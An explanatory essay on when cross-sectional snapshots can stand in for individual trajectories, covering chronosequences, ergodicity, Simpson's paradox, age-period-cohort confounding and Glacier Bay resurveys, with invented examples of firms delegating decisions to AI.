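# Space-for-time substitution and ergodicity: when units at different stages can stand in for one unit's history

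## What does it mean to let many units stand in for one unit over time?

Space-for-time substitution means using differences between units to infer how one unit changes over time. The unit may be a plot of land, a person, a firm or a country. Ecologists rely on it because forests and soils change too slowly to observe within a research career. Psychologists make a similar inference when they compare people to describe what goes on within a person.

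A snapshot, or cross-section, is a set of measurements of many units at one date. A trajectory is the path of one unit over time. A unit's stage is how far it has gone in some process, and researchers measure it either by the time since the process began or by the level the unit has reached. These two measures can rank units differently, since a firm that adopted a technology late may already use it more than a firm that adopted it early. To make the substitution, a researcher orders the units in a snapshot by stage and treats the sequence as one unit's trajectory. Every difference in a snapshot is a difference between units, so the researcher must assume the units are comparable in order to interpret those differences as change over time.

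### Fields and dunes of different ages

The best-known form of the method is the chronosequence. *The use of chronosequences in studies of ecological succession and soil development* (Walker, Wardle and colleagues, 2010) defines this as a set of sites that formed from the same parent material or substrate at different times. For example, in 1942 the ecologist Oosting published a study of abandoned farm fields in the Piedmont of North Carolina. Some had lain idle for one to three years, while others carried pine stands between 11 and 75 years old. Weeds and annual grasses dominated the fields in their first year, asters and ragweed in their second, and a perennial grass in their third. Oosting inferred that pines then close over the grass within 10 to 15 years, and that oaks and hickories replace the pines by 70 or 80 years. He pieced together this history of some eighty years from fields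 that all existed at the same time, without watching any one field go through it.

The sand dunes on the southern shore of Lake Michigan, which Cowles described in 1899, work the same way. As the lake receded, it left beach ridges, with the older ones farther from the water. In the textbook version, a walk inland leads from creeping annuals through dune grass, cottonwoods and pines to oaks, and each belt shows what the belt before it will become.

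Johnson and Miyanishi (2008), in *Testing the assumptions of chronosequences in succession*, set out the conditions under which sites of different ages can stand in for one site's history. The sites must differ only in age, and each must have had the same history of plants, animals, soil, water and climate. If so, every site has repeated the sequence of every older site up to its own present age. They point out that the static life table, which uses the age distribution of a living population as a survival curve, makes the same assumption. Suppose a town has half as many people aged 60 as people aged 30. A static life table would imply that half of all 30-year-olds die before 60, but the ratio would be the same if nobody had died and births had doubled between the two birth years.

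Johnson and Miyanishi reject the textbook interpretation of both the fields and the dunes. Walker and colleagues defend the method because some changes take longer than a researcher's lifetime, but only when independent evidence links the younger sites to the older ones.

### Why a warning of abrupt change needs a long record

A separate line of research starts from the record of a single unit. Lakes, fish stocks and climates can reach a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the system shifts abruptly to a different state. Such shifts are hard to predict because the state may change very little beforehand. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) therefore focuses on how the system recovers from disturbance. As a system nears certain kinds of tipping point, it takes longer and longer to recover from a small disturbance, which is called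 critical slowing down. Similarly, a marble pushed away from the middle of a bowl rolls back more slowly if the bowl is shallower.

Researchers can rarely push a lake or an economy on purpose and time its return. Natural disturbances do the pushing instead, and slow recovery leaves traces in the ordinary fluctuations. In the simplest model that Scheffer and colleagues use, y is the system's deviation from its normal level, and at each step a fraction *a* of the old deviation remains while a new random shock arrives:

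yₙ₊₁ = a·yₙ + σ·εₙ

Here ε is a random number with a standard deviation of one and σ sets the size of the shocks. When recovery is fast, *a* is close to zero and each measurement has little to do with the one before. When recovery is slow, *a* approaches one and successive measurements resemble each other. The correlation between each measurement and the previous one, the lag-1 autocorrelation, is simply *a*. Variance rises too, because old shocks linger and new ones pile on top of them:

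variance = σ² / (1 − a²)

When *a* is 0.5, the variance is about 1.3 times σ². It rises to 5.3 times σ² at 0.9 and about 50 times at 0.99, although the shocks stay the same size. Scheffer and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated population under harvest. Near the threshold, its standard deviation was 0.091 and its autocorrelation was 0.90, compared with 0.016 and 0.76 far from it.

An early-warning signal is a statistic of this kind that researchers expect to change before an abrupt shift. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) collect cases of abrupt shifts without any slowing, including a model in which a population's variance falls as it approaches collapse. They also include cases of slowing that no abrupt shift follows. A rise in variance or autocorrelation is therefore a reason to suspect a coming shift in the right kind of system, but a poor guide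 when nobody knows the system's mechanism.

Even in the right kind of system, the signal takes a long time to measure. The usual procedure is to calculate variance and autocorrelation within a window, slide the window along the record and look for a trend. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, derive how long the window must be. Let α₀ be the original rate of recovery and α the present, slower rate. To detect the rise in variance, the window T must satisfy

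T > 2q² · [(α/√α₀ + α₀/√α) / (α₀ − α)]²

where q sets the level of confidence (1.96 for the conventional 95%). If the recovery rate has fallen by half, T comes to about 113 times the original recovery time, which is the time a disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its size. The baseline needs a window just as long. For a firm that recovers from disturbances in a month by this measure, each window would cover more than nine years.

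Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen applied the method to a system of Atlantic currents. In their model, when a 50-year window is first long enough to detect rising variance, detecting rising autocorrelation still takes about 75 years of data. Oceanographers have monitored these currents continuously only since 2004, so the analysis used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 onward as a proxy. The method also assumes that conditions barely change within a window, which is hard to assume for any organisation that is changing rapidly.

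AI delegation, the handing of tasks or decisions from people to AI systems, is only a few years old. An analyst who wants to know whether a firm is losing its ability to catch and correct errors as it delegates more cannot wait decades for data and has no long historical record to consult. But many other firms and countries are at different levels of delegation today, and one survey can cover them all. Using that survey to predict what will happen to light delegators as they delegate more assumes that they will come to resemble today's heavy delegators.

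### Three invented firms

The following numbers are invented. Three firms delegate some decisions to AI systems, and their staff review a share of those decisions. An analyst surveys the firms twice, a year apart.

| Invented firm | Delegation, year 1 | Review, year 1 | Delegation, year 2 | Review, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

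In the first year, firms that delegate more also review more. Firm C's delegation rate is 40 points higher than firm A's and its review rate is 20 points higher, or 0.5 points of review per point of delegation. Over the next year, delegation rises by 10 points in every firm and review falls by 10, a drop of 1 point of review per point of delegation. From the first year's data alone, the analyst might conclude that firms strengthen their checks as they delegate, and predict that firm A will review 65% of delegated decisions once it delegates 20%. When firm A reaches 20% a year later, it reviews 50%.

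Repeating the survey does not expose the mistake if the analyst looks only at the slope, since review also rises by 0.5 points per point of delegation in the second snapshot. Comparing averages helps here because mean delegation rose from 30 to 40% while mean review fell from 70 to 60%. Following each firm shows directly how its review changes as its delegation changes.

The reversal could arise if Firm C is a bank with a large compliance department, which reviewed heavily before it delegated anything and was therefore able to delegate more. The slope across firms reflects which kinds of firm delegate more, whereas the slope within a firm describes what happened there as delegation grew. Even the slope within a firm does not establish that delegation caused the change. All three firms raised delegation by the same amount in the same year, and a budget cut that hit every review team would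 have produced the same table.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association between two variables in a population that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides the population into subpopulations. Here each firm is a subpopulation of two observations. A straight line fitted to all six observations rises by about 0.37 points for each one-point increase along the horizontal axis, while the line within each firm falls.

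Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, extend the idea to inferring changes within a person from differences between people. People who answer test questions faster also tend to answer more accurately, yet any one person who speeds up makes more mistakes. Advising test-takers to hurry because faster people are more accurate would therefore lead them to make more mistakes. Kievit and colleagues warn that a group-level finding is certain to hold for individuals only under ergodicity, the strict condition that one unit's statistics over a long time equal the statistics across units at one time.

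It is uncertain how often such reversals occur in practice. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables, with two subgroups and two yes-or-no variables, showed a complete reversal. That figure depends on how the tables are generated and does not carry over to firms. People are also bad at noticing reversals. In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, participants saw admissions figures for a fictional university where women had a higher admission rate than men at each of two schools but a lower rate overall, because more women applied to the stricter school. Participants could identify each of these facts and still conclude that the university discriminated against women.

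### Three uses of a snapshot

People who use a snapshot because they lack a long record may have different purposes, and a snapshot can serve one purpose but fail at another.

Some people want to know which states follow which, and roughly when, as Oosting did with the abandoned fields. A reader of the firm example might suppose that firm A will eventually delegate 30% and then 50% of its decisions. The single year of follow-up fits that guess, since every firm delegated more by the end of it. But the inferred path is right only if the units go through the same sequence.

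Others want to know how two variables are related, such as how much review changes when delegation rises. A snapshot can give the wrong answer even when the path it suggests looks right. The invented firms all moved toward higher delegation, as the ordering by stage suggested, but review moved in the opposite direction from the one the snapshot implied.

Researchers may also use a snapshot to look for weakening recovery, with variation across units taking the place of variation over time. Some theory supports this for units that influence one another. Scheffer and colleagues describe models of dryland vegetation in which the plant cover changes from a maze-like pattern to isolated spots as the climate dries toward a threshold, so a single aerial photograph could provide a warning. They add that no single spatial pattern precedes every kind of transition, and that the analyst has to know what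 class of system is involved. Firms in a survey may have no ties comparable to those between neighbouring patches of plants, and much of the variation among them may come from lasting differences. In the invented example, the standard deviation of review across the three firms is 10 points in both years. It would be the same whether each firm took a day or a year to return to its usual level of review after a disturbance.

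## When does a snapshot match a trajectory?

A snapshot can measure recovery only if units have no lasting differences like those among the three invented firms. Ergodicity is the formal version of this requirement. A snapshot can show how two variables are related within a unit only if the lasting differences between units are unrelated to the variable on the horizontal axis. To show the path units follow from stage to stage, it needs units at the same stage to behave alike, regardless of when they started or the calendar date.

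### Averages over time and averages across units

Suppose an analyst measures N units on T occasions, and let xᵢ(t) be the value for unit i at time t. The average across units at one time adds up the units and divides by their number:

average across units = (1/N) · Σᵢ xᵢ(t)

The average over time adds up the occasions for a single unit:

average over time = (1/T) · Σₜ xᵢ(t)

Mangalam and Kelty-Stephen (2020), in *Point estimates, Simpson's paradox and nonergodicity in biological sciences*, call a quantity ergodic if its average across units and its average over time for one unit converge on the same number, with probability one, as the number of units and the length of the record grow. In their example, someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it many times, scoring heads as 1 and tails as 0. If both coins are fair, the average across many such experiments is ½, and so is the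 long-run average of either coin. If one coin is fair and the other has two heads, the average across experiments is ¾, which matches neither the fair coin's long-run average of ½ nor the two-headed coin's average of 1.

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates the same requirement with a spreadsheet that has a hundred people in the rows and a hundred occasions in the columns. Under ergodicity, the average of any column equals the average of any row. For example, if 20% of a population smokes, everyone in it would have to be a smoker for 20% of their life.

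Ergodicity requires stationarity, which means that a unit's statistical properties do not change over time. According to *Major Problems in Clinical Psychological Science and How to Address them*, this requires a constant mean, a constant variance, and a dependence between measurements that varies only with the time separating them. A firm whose review rate fluctuates around 60% for decades, always by similar amounts and at a similar pace, is stationary. Variation alone therefore does not rule out ergodicity, and *Statistics is not measurement* is too sweeping when it lists variation with change and development as things that do.

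The other requirement is homogeneity, meaning that all units have the same statistical properties. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, include the mean among these properties. Firms that respond identically to every disturbance are still not homogeneous if one fluctuates around 60% and another around 80%.

When both conditions hold, the spread of a hundred firms' review rates on one day matches the spread of one firm's rate over a long record, so variance across units can replace variance over time. Equal means alone would not justify this substitution. Mangalam and Kelty-Stephen describe a cymbal in a jazz drum solo, which keeps the same average position while the size of its swings changes from beat to beat. Even an ergodic snapshot measures each unit only once, so an analyst who wants the autocorrelation must measure the units at least twice.

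The concept of ergodicity came from thermodynamics, and the psychologist Peter Molenaar brought it into psychology. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell give the same warning as Kievit and colleagues and add that processes rarely meet the conditions. The warning is right for a claim that a snapshot matches a trajectory on every statistic, but many uses of a snapshot need only some statistics to match.

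### When the slope between units equals the slope within them

Hamaker and Schuurman give a hypothetical example in which, as with the three firms, the pattern across units is the reverse of the pattern within each one. A drink lowers everyone's anxiety by the same amount, yet on a single evening the people who drank more are more anxious, because people who usually drink more also tend to be more anxious.

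A short calculation shows how much such differences matter. Suppose each unit follows

Yᵢ = uᵢ + b·xᵢ

where b is the slope within every unit and uᵢ is a lasting level that belongs to unit i. A straight line fitted across the units in one snapshot then has the slope

slope between units = b + (slope of u on x across the units)

In the invented firms, Y is review and x is delegation. Review fell by one point for each extra point of delegation, so b is −1. Adding delegation back to review gives lasting levels of 70 for firm A, 100 for firm B and 130 for firm C. These levels rise by 1.5 points for each point of delegation. The slope across the firms is therefore −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, the figure that misled the analyst.

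The two slopes agree when the lasting levels have no linear association with x. The levels can differ widely, which violates homogeneity and therefore ergodicity, and the slopes will still agree. So ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for applying a group result to an individual, as Adolf and Fried have argued in psychology.

The calculation assumes that b is the same in every unit. Hamaker and Schuurman give an example where b differs, based on Schmitz and Skinner's study of schoolchildren. Some children put in more effort after they felt in control of their work, while others relaxed and put in less. Even if the children's lasting levels didn't distort the slope across them, it could at best be an average of the two responses. If the groups were the same size and their responses equally strong, that average would be zero, even though no child's own response was zero.

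### Units that move through stages

An abandoned field has weeds in its first year and oaks in its eightieth. Its mean tree cover changes over time, so it is not stationary and cannot be strictly ergodic. MATILDA's *Ergodicity*, a methods page by Schuurman and Hamaker, applies this to all developmental processes, which are non-stationary by definition. A firm that delegates more each year is also non-stationary, so it cannot be strictly ergodic either.

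A chronosequence therefore needs an assumption other than ergodicity. One that works is that a unit's expected outcome depends only on its stage *a*, through some curve f(a). Each unit's expected outcome then follows f as the unit ages, and sorting a snapshot by stage traces out the same curve. Units can have different means at a given moment, but they must share the same curve, and it must not shift from one calendar year to the next. Johnson and Miyanishi's requirement that sites differ only in age is a strict way to ensure this.

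Recovery is harder to measure in units that are moving between stages. If the analyst pools firms at all stages, the differences between stages add to the spread. If the analyst compares only firms at the same stage, each firm must stay near that stage for much longer than it takes to recover from a disturbance. Otherwise the analyst can't separate its recovery from its recent movement. Hamaker and Schuurman point out that a process may be roughly stationary over one stretch of time and not over another. Tree cover hardly changes in a month, but a firm may change a great deal during a reorganisation.

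### Stage, calendar date and start date

A curve that depends only on stage leaves out period effects and cohort effects. A period effect influences all units at the same calendar date, as when a new AI model becomes available for every firm to buy. A cohort effect is a lasting influence of when a unit started. For instance, a firm that first delegated in 2022 may have built habits around weak systems and kept them.

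Let *a* be the stage, measured in years since the unit started, *t* the calendar date and *c* the start date. If each has a straight-line effect, the outcome is

Y = αa + βt + γc

A unit's start date is the calendar date minus its stage, so c = t − a. Substituting this into the equation gives

Y = (α − γ)a + (β + γ)t

In one snapshot *t* is the same for all units, so the slope along the stages is α − γ. To follow one unit, the analyst holds *c* fixed and lets *t* rise with *a*. Putting t = a + c into the original equation gives

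Y = (α + β)a + (β + γ)c

The slope along one trajectory is therefore α + β. The two slopes are equal only if β = −γ, for example when neither the calendar date nor the start date has any effect.

Suppose Y is the percentage of decisions that a firm delegates, with α = 5, β = 4 and γ = 0. Each additional year of experience raises delegation by 5 points, and each calendar year raises it by another 4 points in every firm because the tools improve. In 2026, firms with two, three and four years of experience delegate 10, 15 and 20% of their decisions. The firm with two years of experience then gains 9 points a year and reaches 28% in 2028, but an analyst who reads the snapshot as a trajectory would expect it to gain 5 points a year and reach only 20%.

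The gap between the slopes is (α + β) − (α − γ), or β + γ. Units at a fixed stage also differ by this amount from one calendar year to the next. In the example, firms with two years' experience delegate 10% in 2026 and 14% in 2027. That four-point difference equals the gap between the slopes, 9 and 5. A second snapshot can therefore reveal the mismatch even if it covers different firms, provided that the straight-line model holds and the firms in both snapshots are comparable.

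A snapshot can match a trajectory because opposite effects cancel. With α = 5, β = 4 and γ = −4, both rise by 9 points a year. The snapshot then predicts the path correctly, but experience contributes only 5 of the 9 points, and β and γ may not continue to cancel.

Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, derive the same two slopes for people, with age in place of stage. They warn that researchers wrongly believe that following one group over time escapes the problem. A trajectory shows what happened to a unit, but the effect of the unit's own stage remains mixed with the effect of the passing years. Collecting many snapshots and many trajectories does not separate them either. In the invented example such data would establish that α − γ = 5 and α + β = 9, and many combinations satisfy both equations:

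| α (stage) | β (calendar date) | γ (start date) | Snapshot slope | Trajectory slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

All three rows fit the data equally well and give the same forecast as long as the trends continue. But if the tools stop improving, a firm in the top row would slow to 5 points a year, while one in the bottom row would stay at 9.

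Fosse and Winship stress that only the straight-line parts of the effects are inseparable. Bends and jumps can be told apart, so a sudden rise in delegation at every firm in the year of a new release would show up as a period effect. Assumptions about the signs of the effects also narrow the range for α. If neither a later calendar date nor a later start lowers delegation in the example, α must lie between 5 and 9.

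People may learn words when young and lose some in old age, but education also expanded from one birth cohort to the next. So if a snapshot shows that 75-year-olds have smaller vocabularies than 50-year-olds, the older group may have forgotten words or never learned them.

*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that the standard model is conceptually wrong to treat age, period and cohort as independent influences that add up. For example, instead of giving every firm the same 4 points, better tools might speed up new adopters and do little for firms that have already rebuilt their work around older systems. The slope across stages would then differ from one snapshot to the next, so no single correction would work for all of them.

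Measuring stage by the level a unit has reached avoids the exact equation c = t − a, but that level depends partly on the firm's own character. Firms that reach 50% delegation quickly may have the strongest staff or be the most careless, so the comparison could again mistake lasting differences between firms for effects of stage.

### Units that disappear

A snapshot can show a trend with stage even when stage, calendar date and start date have no effect on any unit. Imagine a hundred firms that all start together. Fifty hold steady at a score of 40 and fifty at 60, so the average is 50. Some years later, half of the low-scoring firms have closed. The average of the survivors is

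(25 × 40 + 50 × 60) / 75 = 53.3

No firm's score has changed. If a similar group of a hundred firms has just started, a snapshot of both groups shows an average of 50 among the young firms and 53.3 among the old ones. The analyst would conclude that firms improve by 3.3 points as they age.

This is selective loss. The units that disappear differ from those that remain, so the oldest units in a snapshot are survivors that do not represent their original group. Random loss would make the average less precise but would not bias it. An analyst who knew that half of the low-scoring firms had closed could count each surviving low-scoring firm twice and recover the average of 50. A single snapshot does not contain that information because it leaves out the closed firms.

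Migration research faces this problem because some immigrants return home. According to *Immigrant Wealth Stratification and Return Migration*, between 670,000 and 870,000 Mexican immigrants left the United States for Mexico in each five-year period between 1990 and 2000, and more than a million did so between 2010 and 2015. Studies that include only those who stayed give an incomplete picture of how immigrants build up wealth. For instance, if poorer migrants were more likely to leave, average wealth would rise with years of residence even if nobody saved anything.

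The direction of the error depends on who leaves, which researchers often do not know. *Immigrant assimilation in health care utilisation in Spain* uses separate cross-sections to estimate how migrants' health care use changes with years in the country. If the migrants who return home are in worse health than those who stay, the estimates are too low. The paper found little evidence about return migration and health in Spain, and mixed results from other countries.

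Following the same units over time removes the false trend in the invented example, because each surviving firm's score is flat. It does not show what the closed firms would have done had they survived. This is a serious gap for an early-warning signal, because the behaviour that matters most is that of the failed firms before they failed.

### Units that settle in different states

Units can also have different averages over time even if they follow the same rules, fluctuate steadily and all survive. Suppose a hundred identical lakes can each settle into a clear state or a murky one. On an invented scale of murkiness, clear lakes fluctuate around 20 and murky lakes around 80, each by about 2 points. Small disturbances change a lake's murkiness but never move it from one state to the other.

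If half of the lakes are clear, the average across them is 50. A lake that never crosses the barrier has an average over time of 20 if it is clear and 80 if it is murky, however long the record. The standard deviation is about 30 points across the lakes but 2 points within each lake. An analyst who read the 30 points as a sign of slow recovery would see a warning even though all the lakes may be recovering quickly.

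Mangalam and Kelty-Stephen make the same point with a die. Someone rolls it once today, and the result is kept as the value for every future date. The process is stationary, since nothing changes after the roll, and the average across many such rolls is 3.5. The average over time for any one roll is the number rolled, from 1 to 6.

The lakes show why the wording of the homogeneity condition matters. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* quotes a version that requires every subject to follow "exactly the same dynamical laws" and to have constant statistical characteristics. The lakes meet both conditions but are still not ergodic. Hamaker and Schuurman's version excludes them because it also requires every subject to have the same mean over time.

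Occasional large storms could flip a lake from one state to the other. The time average would then approach the average across lakes, but only over a record that contains many flips. If a lake flipped about once in two centuries, a hundred years of data would usually cover only one state. A system can therefore be ergodic in theory even if its time average doesn't approach the average across units within any period that matters to the analyst.

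Averaging across units that jump also hides the jump. Suppose ten lakes each switch from clear to murky in a single year, but at different ages, one at each age from 1 to 10. The share of clear lakes falls by ten percentage points with each year of age, and a curve through the averages shows a slow decline that no lake went through. Mangalam and Kelty-Stephen describe a similar effect in networks of nerve cells, where average activity can be flat even if each cell has a burst at its own time. A smooth sequence in a snapshot is thus weak evidence that individual units change smoothly. The whole distribution would at least show that the lakes form two clusters with nothing between them.

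### Different dynamics behind the same snapshot

Cell biologists face these problems acutely because measuring which genes are active in a single cell usually destroys it. Instead of following one cell, they collect thousands at different points of development and reconstruct a typical cell's path from the snapshot. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, show that many different dynamics can produce the same distribution of cells, even when the data are perfect.

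Their argument starts from a balance equation that counts the cells in each small region of possible states:

∂c/∂t = −∇(cv) + Rc

Here *c* is the density of cells in a given state and *v* is the average velocity at which cells there change state. *R* is the net rate at which cells enter or leave through division, death or migration. The left side is the change in the number of cells in that state over time. The right side adds the cells that move in from neighbouring states, subtracts those that move out, and includes the net gain or loss given by *R*. Of these quantities, a snapshot provides only *c*.

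The same accounting works for firms. Imagine a hundred firms spread evenly between 0 and 100% delegation, with the number at each level constant from year to year. If ten new firms enter at 0% each year and ten leave at 100%, every firm could be climbing by 10 points a year. If twenty enter and leave, they could be climbing by 20 points. If firms enter at 100% and leave at 0%, they are moving down. If none enter or leave, they may not be moving. All four cases produce the same snapshot, so the snapshot alone is not enough to determine the speed or direction of change.

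Even if we knew the entries and exits, we could work out only the net flow. A net rise of ten firms a year past the 50% mark could mean that ten firms went up and none came down, or sixty went up and fifty came down. A forecast for one firm would be fairly reliable in the first case and close to chance in the second.

Cycles are also invisible in a snapshot. If units are spread evenly around a loop of three states, the snapshot looks the same whether they move clockwise, move anticlockwise or swap places at random. Mathematically, adding any circulating velocity *u* to *v* leaves the density unchanged, as long as ∇(cu) = 0. Weinreb and colleagues also note that hidden properties, such as a cell's position in the tissue, may send two cells with identical measurements down different paths. Firm C's large compliance department would be such a property in a survey that recorded only delegation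 and review.

To get a unique answer, the analyst must add assumptions. Weinreb and colleagues assume that a cell's measured state alone determines the probabilities of its future states, which rules out any influence from hidden properties or past states. They also assume no cycles, so that cells drift downhill on a fixed landscape, subject to random noise. The analyst must also supply the rates of entry and exit, the strength of the noise and the rate at which the whole distribution is changing. Weinreb and colleagues set this last rate to zero by studying tissues in a steady state. A population can be steady in this sense while every unit in it changes, just as a school keeps the same mix of ages although each pupil grows older.

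Weinreb and colleagues tested their method on 200 cells sampled from a simulated process in which cells develop into one of two types. With the correct rates and noise, the method's predictions of each cell's fate and of the order of events both had correlations above 0.96 with the truth. When those inputs were wrong by a factor of five, the correlation for order stayed above 0.93, but the correlation for fate could fall to about 0.77. Rough outside knowledge may thus be enough to put states in order but not to predict where a particular unit will end up.

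They also simulated two genes that suppress each other, forming a switch with two stable states. Here the method predicted fates with a correlation above 0.98 and timing with a correlation above 0.89, but these figures come from the noise setting that worked best, which an analyst with real data would not know. This result does not conflict with the lake example, because the simulated cells all began in an uncommitted state between the two stable ones and the sample included cells on their way to each, whereas a snapshot of settled lakes includes none in transit. In another simulation, cells circulated through a cycle before they committed to a type. The method could not predict which type the uncommitted cells would become, and it underestimated how long they stayed in the cycle.

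Weinreb and colleagues tested their method on 3,803 real blood-forming cells from adult mice. They compared the predicted fates with earlier experiments in which biologists had grown such cells and recorded what they became. The correlation was 0.91 after they left out one cell population, for which their prediction contradicted the original experiment but agreed with more recent ones. This is good evidence that a snapshot can support predictions about individual trajectories under favourable conditions. The conditions were favourable here because adult bone marrow renews itself at a steady rate and decades of research had supplied estimates of how fast its cells divide and disappear.

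Even a correct path is little help in predicting what an intervention would do. A recent review, *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*, notes that trajectories inferred from snapshots neither establish which cells descend from which nor predict how cells respond to a disturbance. Biologists have therefore looked for ways to follow cells over time, even though measuring a cell destroys it. Weinreb, in *Inference of high-dimensional dynamics/Single-cell lineage tracing*, describes marking cells with DNA barcodes that their descendants inherit. By sampling some relatives early and others late, a researcher can find out what became of cells much like those destroyed in the first measurement.

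## What did ecologists find when they went back to the same sites?

Measuring a patch of forest does not destroy it, so ecologists, unlike cell biologists, can return to the same unit. A resurvey, which measures the same units again later, can test predictions made from a snapshot. Where nobody marked plots early enough, tree rings and buried pollen preserve part of a site's past. Some snapshots predicted later changes well, while others described a history that no site went through. Predictions about overall properties, such as how much ground the plants cover, held somewhat more often than predictions about which species would follow which.

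### Four textbook successions

Johnson and Miyanishi reviewed four standard textbook examples of succession: sand dunes, ponds and bogs, the rubble left by retreating glaciers, and abandoned farm fields. They compared each with evidence from permanent plots, pollen and reconstructed forest stands, and concluded that the textbook sequence was wrong in all four.

On the Lake Michigan dunes, sea rocket, one of the annuals that dune grass supposedly replaces, grows near the water on a strip of beach that high waves sweep bare every year. The waves keep the two plants apart, so the strip does not turn into grassland over time. The cottonwoods farther inland did not invade older grass either. Their seedlings need moist hollows close to the water table, and the sand piled up around the young trees afterwards. Using dates he published in 1958, Olson compared dunes of the same age and found that their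 vegetation varied widely with their position and history of disturbance. Lichter later sowed and planted supposedly late species, including white pine and red oak, on young dunes, and the plants became established.

Ponds often have rings of vegetation around them, from floating plants through reeds and sedges to trees. Textbooks treat the rings as stages by which a pond fills in and becomes forest. Heinselman reconstructed the past of Myrtle Lake in Minnesota from its peat layers and found that the bog had spread outward while the water table rose, and that the open water had survived at a higher level. In a group of dune ponds near Lake Michigan, cattails dominated the oldest, so they looked like the outcome of 3,000 years of development. Pollen from the oldest pond showed that they had taken over only in the last 150 years, after people disturbed the area. A small Michigan bog switched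 back and forth between shrubs and forest as its water level changed.

Several botanists, including Oosting himself, had noticed that pines were often present in fields within a year of abandonment. The pines became dominant later partly because they grow more slowly than weeds, and they did not have to wait for earlier plants to prepare the soil. This undermines the usual explanation of the sequence more than the sequence itself, since pines could still dominate after grasses. Permanent plots test the sequence more directly. Researchers have followed ten fields in New Jersey since 1958, and the grass stage that an earlier chronosequence had suggested did not appear. Some early herbs also persisted for a long time and peaked more than once. In the prairie region, 32 years of plot data did not support an orderly four-stage sequence from weeds to prairie.

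Small accidents at the start, such as the season of abandonment, the last crop and the seeds available nearby, influenced what grew in a field. After farmers harvested sweet potatoes in late autumn from two North Carolina fields, ragweed dominated one the next year and horseweed dominated the other.

These cases are strong evidence that a neat and widely accepted sequence can be false. They are weaker evidence about how often the method fails, because Johnson and Miyanishi chose them for their fame. The permanent plots they cite for old fields are also different from the plots Oosting used to infer his history, so they show that his sequence does not apply everywhere, but not that it failed in his own fields. Still, if every study assumes that its sites share a history, agreement among the studies does not test that assumption. This is Johnson and Miyanishi's reply, and a good one, to a journal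 editor who remarked that so many chronosequences could not all be wrong.

### Glacier Bay

Visitors to Glacier Bay in Alaska have recorded the position of the ice since George Vancouver's voyage in the 1790s, so the ages of the sites are well documented. Ecologists compared land that had emerged at different dates and inferred that mosses and a mat-forming plant called *Dryas* came first, then willows, then alder thickets after about 50 years, and finally a spruce and hemlock forest. Alder takes nitrogen from the air and adds it to the soil, so textbooks explained that it prepared the ground for spruce.

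Fastie (1995), in *Causes and Ecosystem Consequences of Multiple Pathways of Primary Succession*, tested this history with tree-ring records from 850 trees at 10 sites. A spruce that starts under alder forms narrow rings while the alder shades it, and wider ones once it grows above the thicket. Johnson and Miyanishi recount that spruces at sites of intermediate age showed this pattern, but those at the three oldest sites did not. Spruce had also colonised the oldest sites much faster. The oldest forests had therefore never gone through the alder stage that the younger sites were now in.

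Fastie found that the communities had followed three different paths, so they did not form a single chronosequence. On land that emerged before 1840, spruce arrived early and hemlock was present. Alder became important and long-lived only on land that emerged after 1840, and cottonwood joined the tallest trees only on land that emerged after 1900.

The most likely explanation is the distance that seeds had to travel. The three oldest sites were 1.2 to 4 km from surviving old forest with spruce when the ice left them, while the younger sites were 7.5 to 34 km away. Spruce could reach the oldest sites quickly, but farther up the bay, plants that disperse more easily, such as willow and alder, arrived before it. Distance to the nearest spruce seed source accounted for up to 58% of the variation between sites in early spruce establishment. Differences in soil texture and rock type could not explain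 why the sites developed differently. Because the ice retreated steadily up the bay, the older sites were also nearer the seeds, so someone comparing the sites at a single point in time could easily mistake this cohort effect for an effect of age.

Ecologists made the same mistake about soil nitrogen. The oldest sites contained less nitrogen than some younger ones, so they inferred that nitrogen declines late in succession. In *Two centuries of primary succession at Glacier Bay, Alaska*, Fastie (1994) compared measurements from 1952 and 1989 at the same sites and found no such decline. The oldest sites had less nitrogen because alder had never been important there. On the younger land, nitrogen had accumulated at 2.3 to 3.6 grams per square metre per year.

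An experiment by Chapin and colleagues also cast doubt on alder's supposed role. Spruce seeds did not germinate or survive significantly better at alder sites than at sites with only pioneer plants, and alder generally slowed seedling growth. Fastie found far fewer spruces in alder thickets, although the trees that survived there seemed to benefit from the richer soil. Researchers had inferred the wrong sequence from the snapshot and then proposed a mechanism to explain it.

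A second group of plots at Glacier Bay allows a longer test. The ecologist William Cooper marked them out in 1916 on land that had emerged 17 to 37 years earlier. Buma, Bisbing and colleagues (2017), in *A foundation of ecology rediscovered*, found eight of them again in 2016 using his compass directions, old photographs and a metal detector. Land that emerged at about the same time elsewhere in the bay usually carries conifer forest by now, but willow dominated five of Cooper's plots, alder two and spruce only one.

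Age does not explain the difference. Willow dominated plots on the oldest land, which emerged in 1879, and on the youngest, which emerged in 1899. The two alder plots emerged in 1892 and are nearest the mouth of the bay, where seeds come from. The one plot with spruce had the least willow during its first 50 years. Buma and colleagues infer that willow arrived early and then kept other species out with its shade, leaf litter and ability to spread without seeds.

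In the early decades, older plots had more plant cover and more willows, as Cooper expected. A resurvey after 20 years could therefore have supported his view that time since the ice retreated controls succession, although the plots later developed in different ways. CU Denver's *Ecologist revives world's longest running succession study* reports that after a few decades of competition, the plots hardly changed for about 50 years. Anyone who visited only during those 50 years might have concluded that willows were the final stage of succession.

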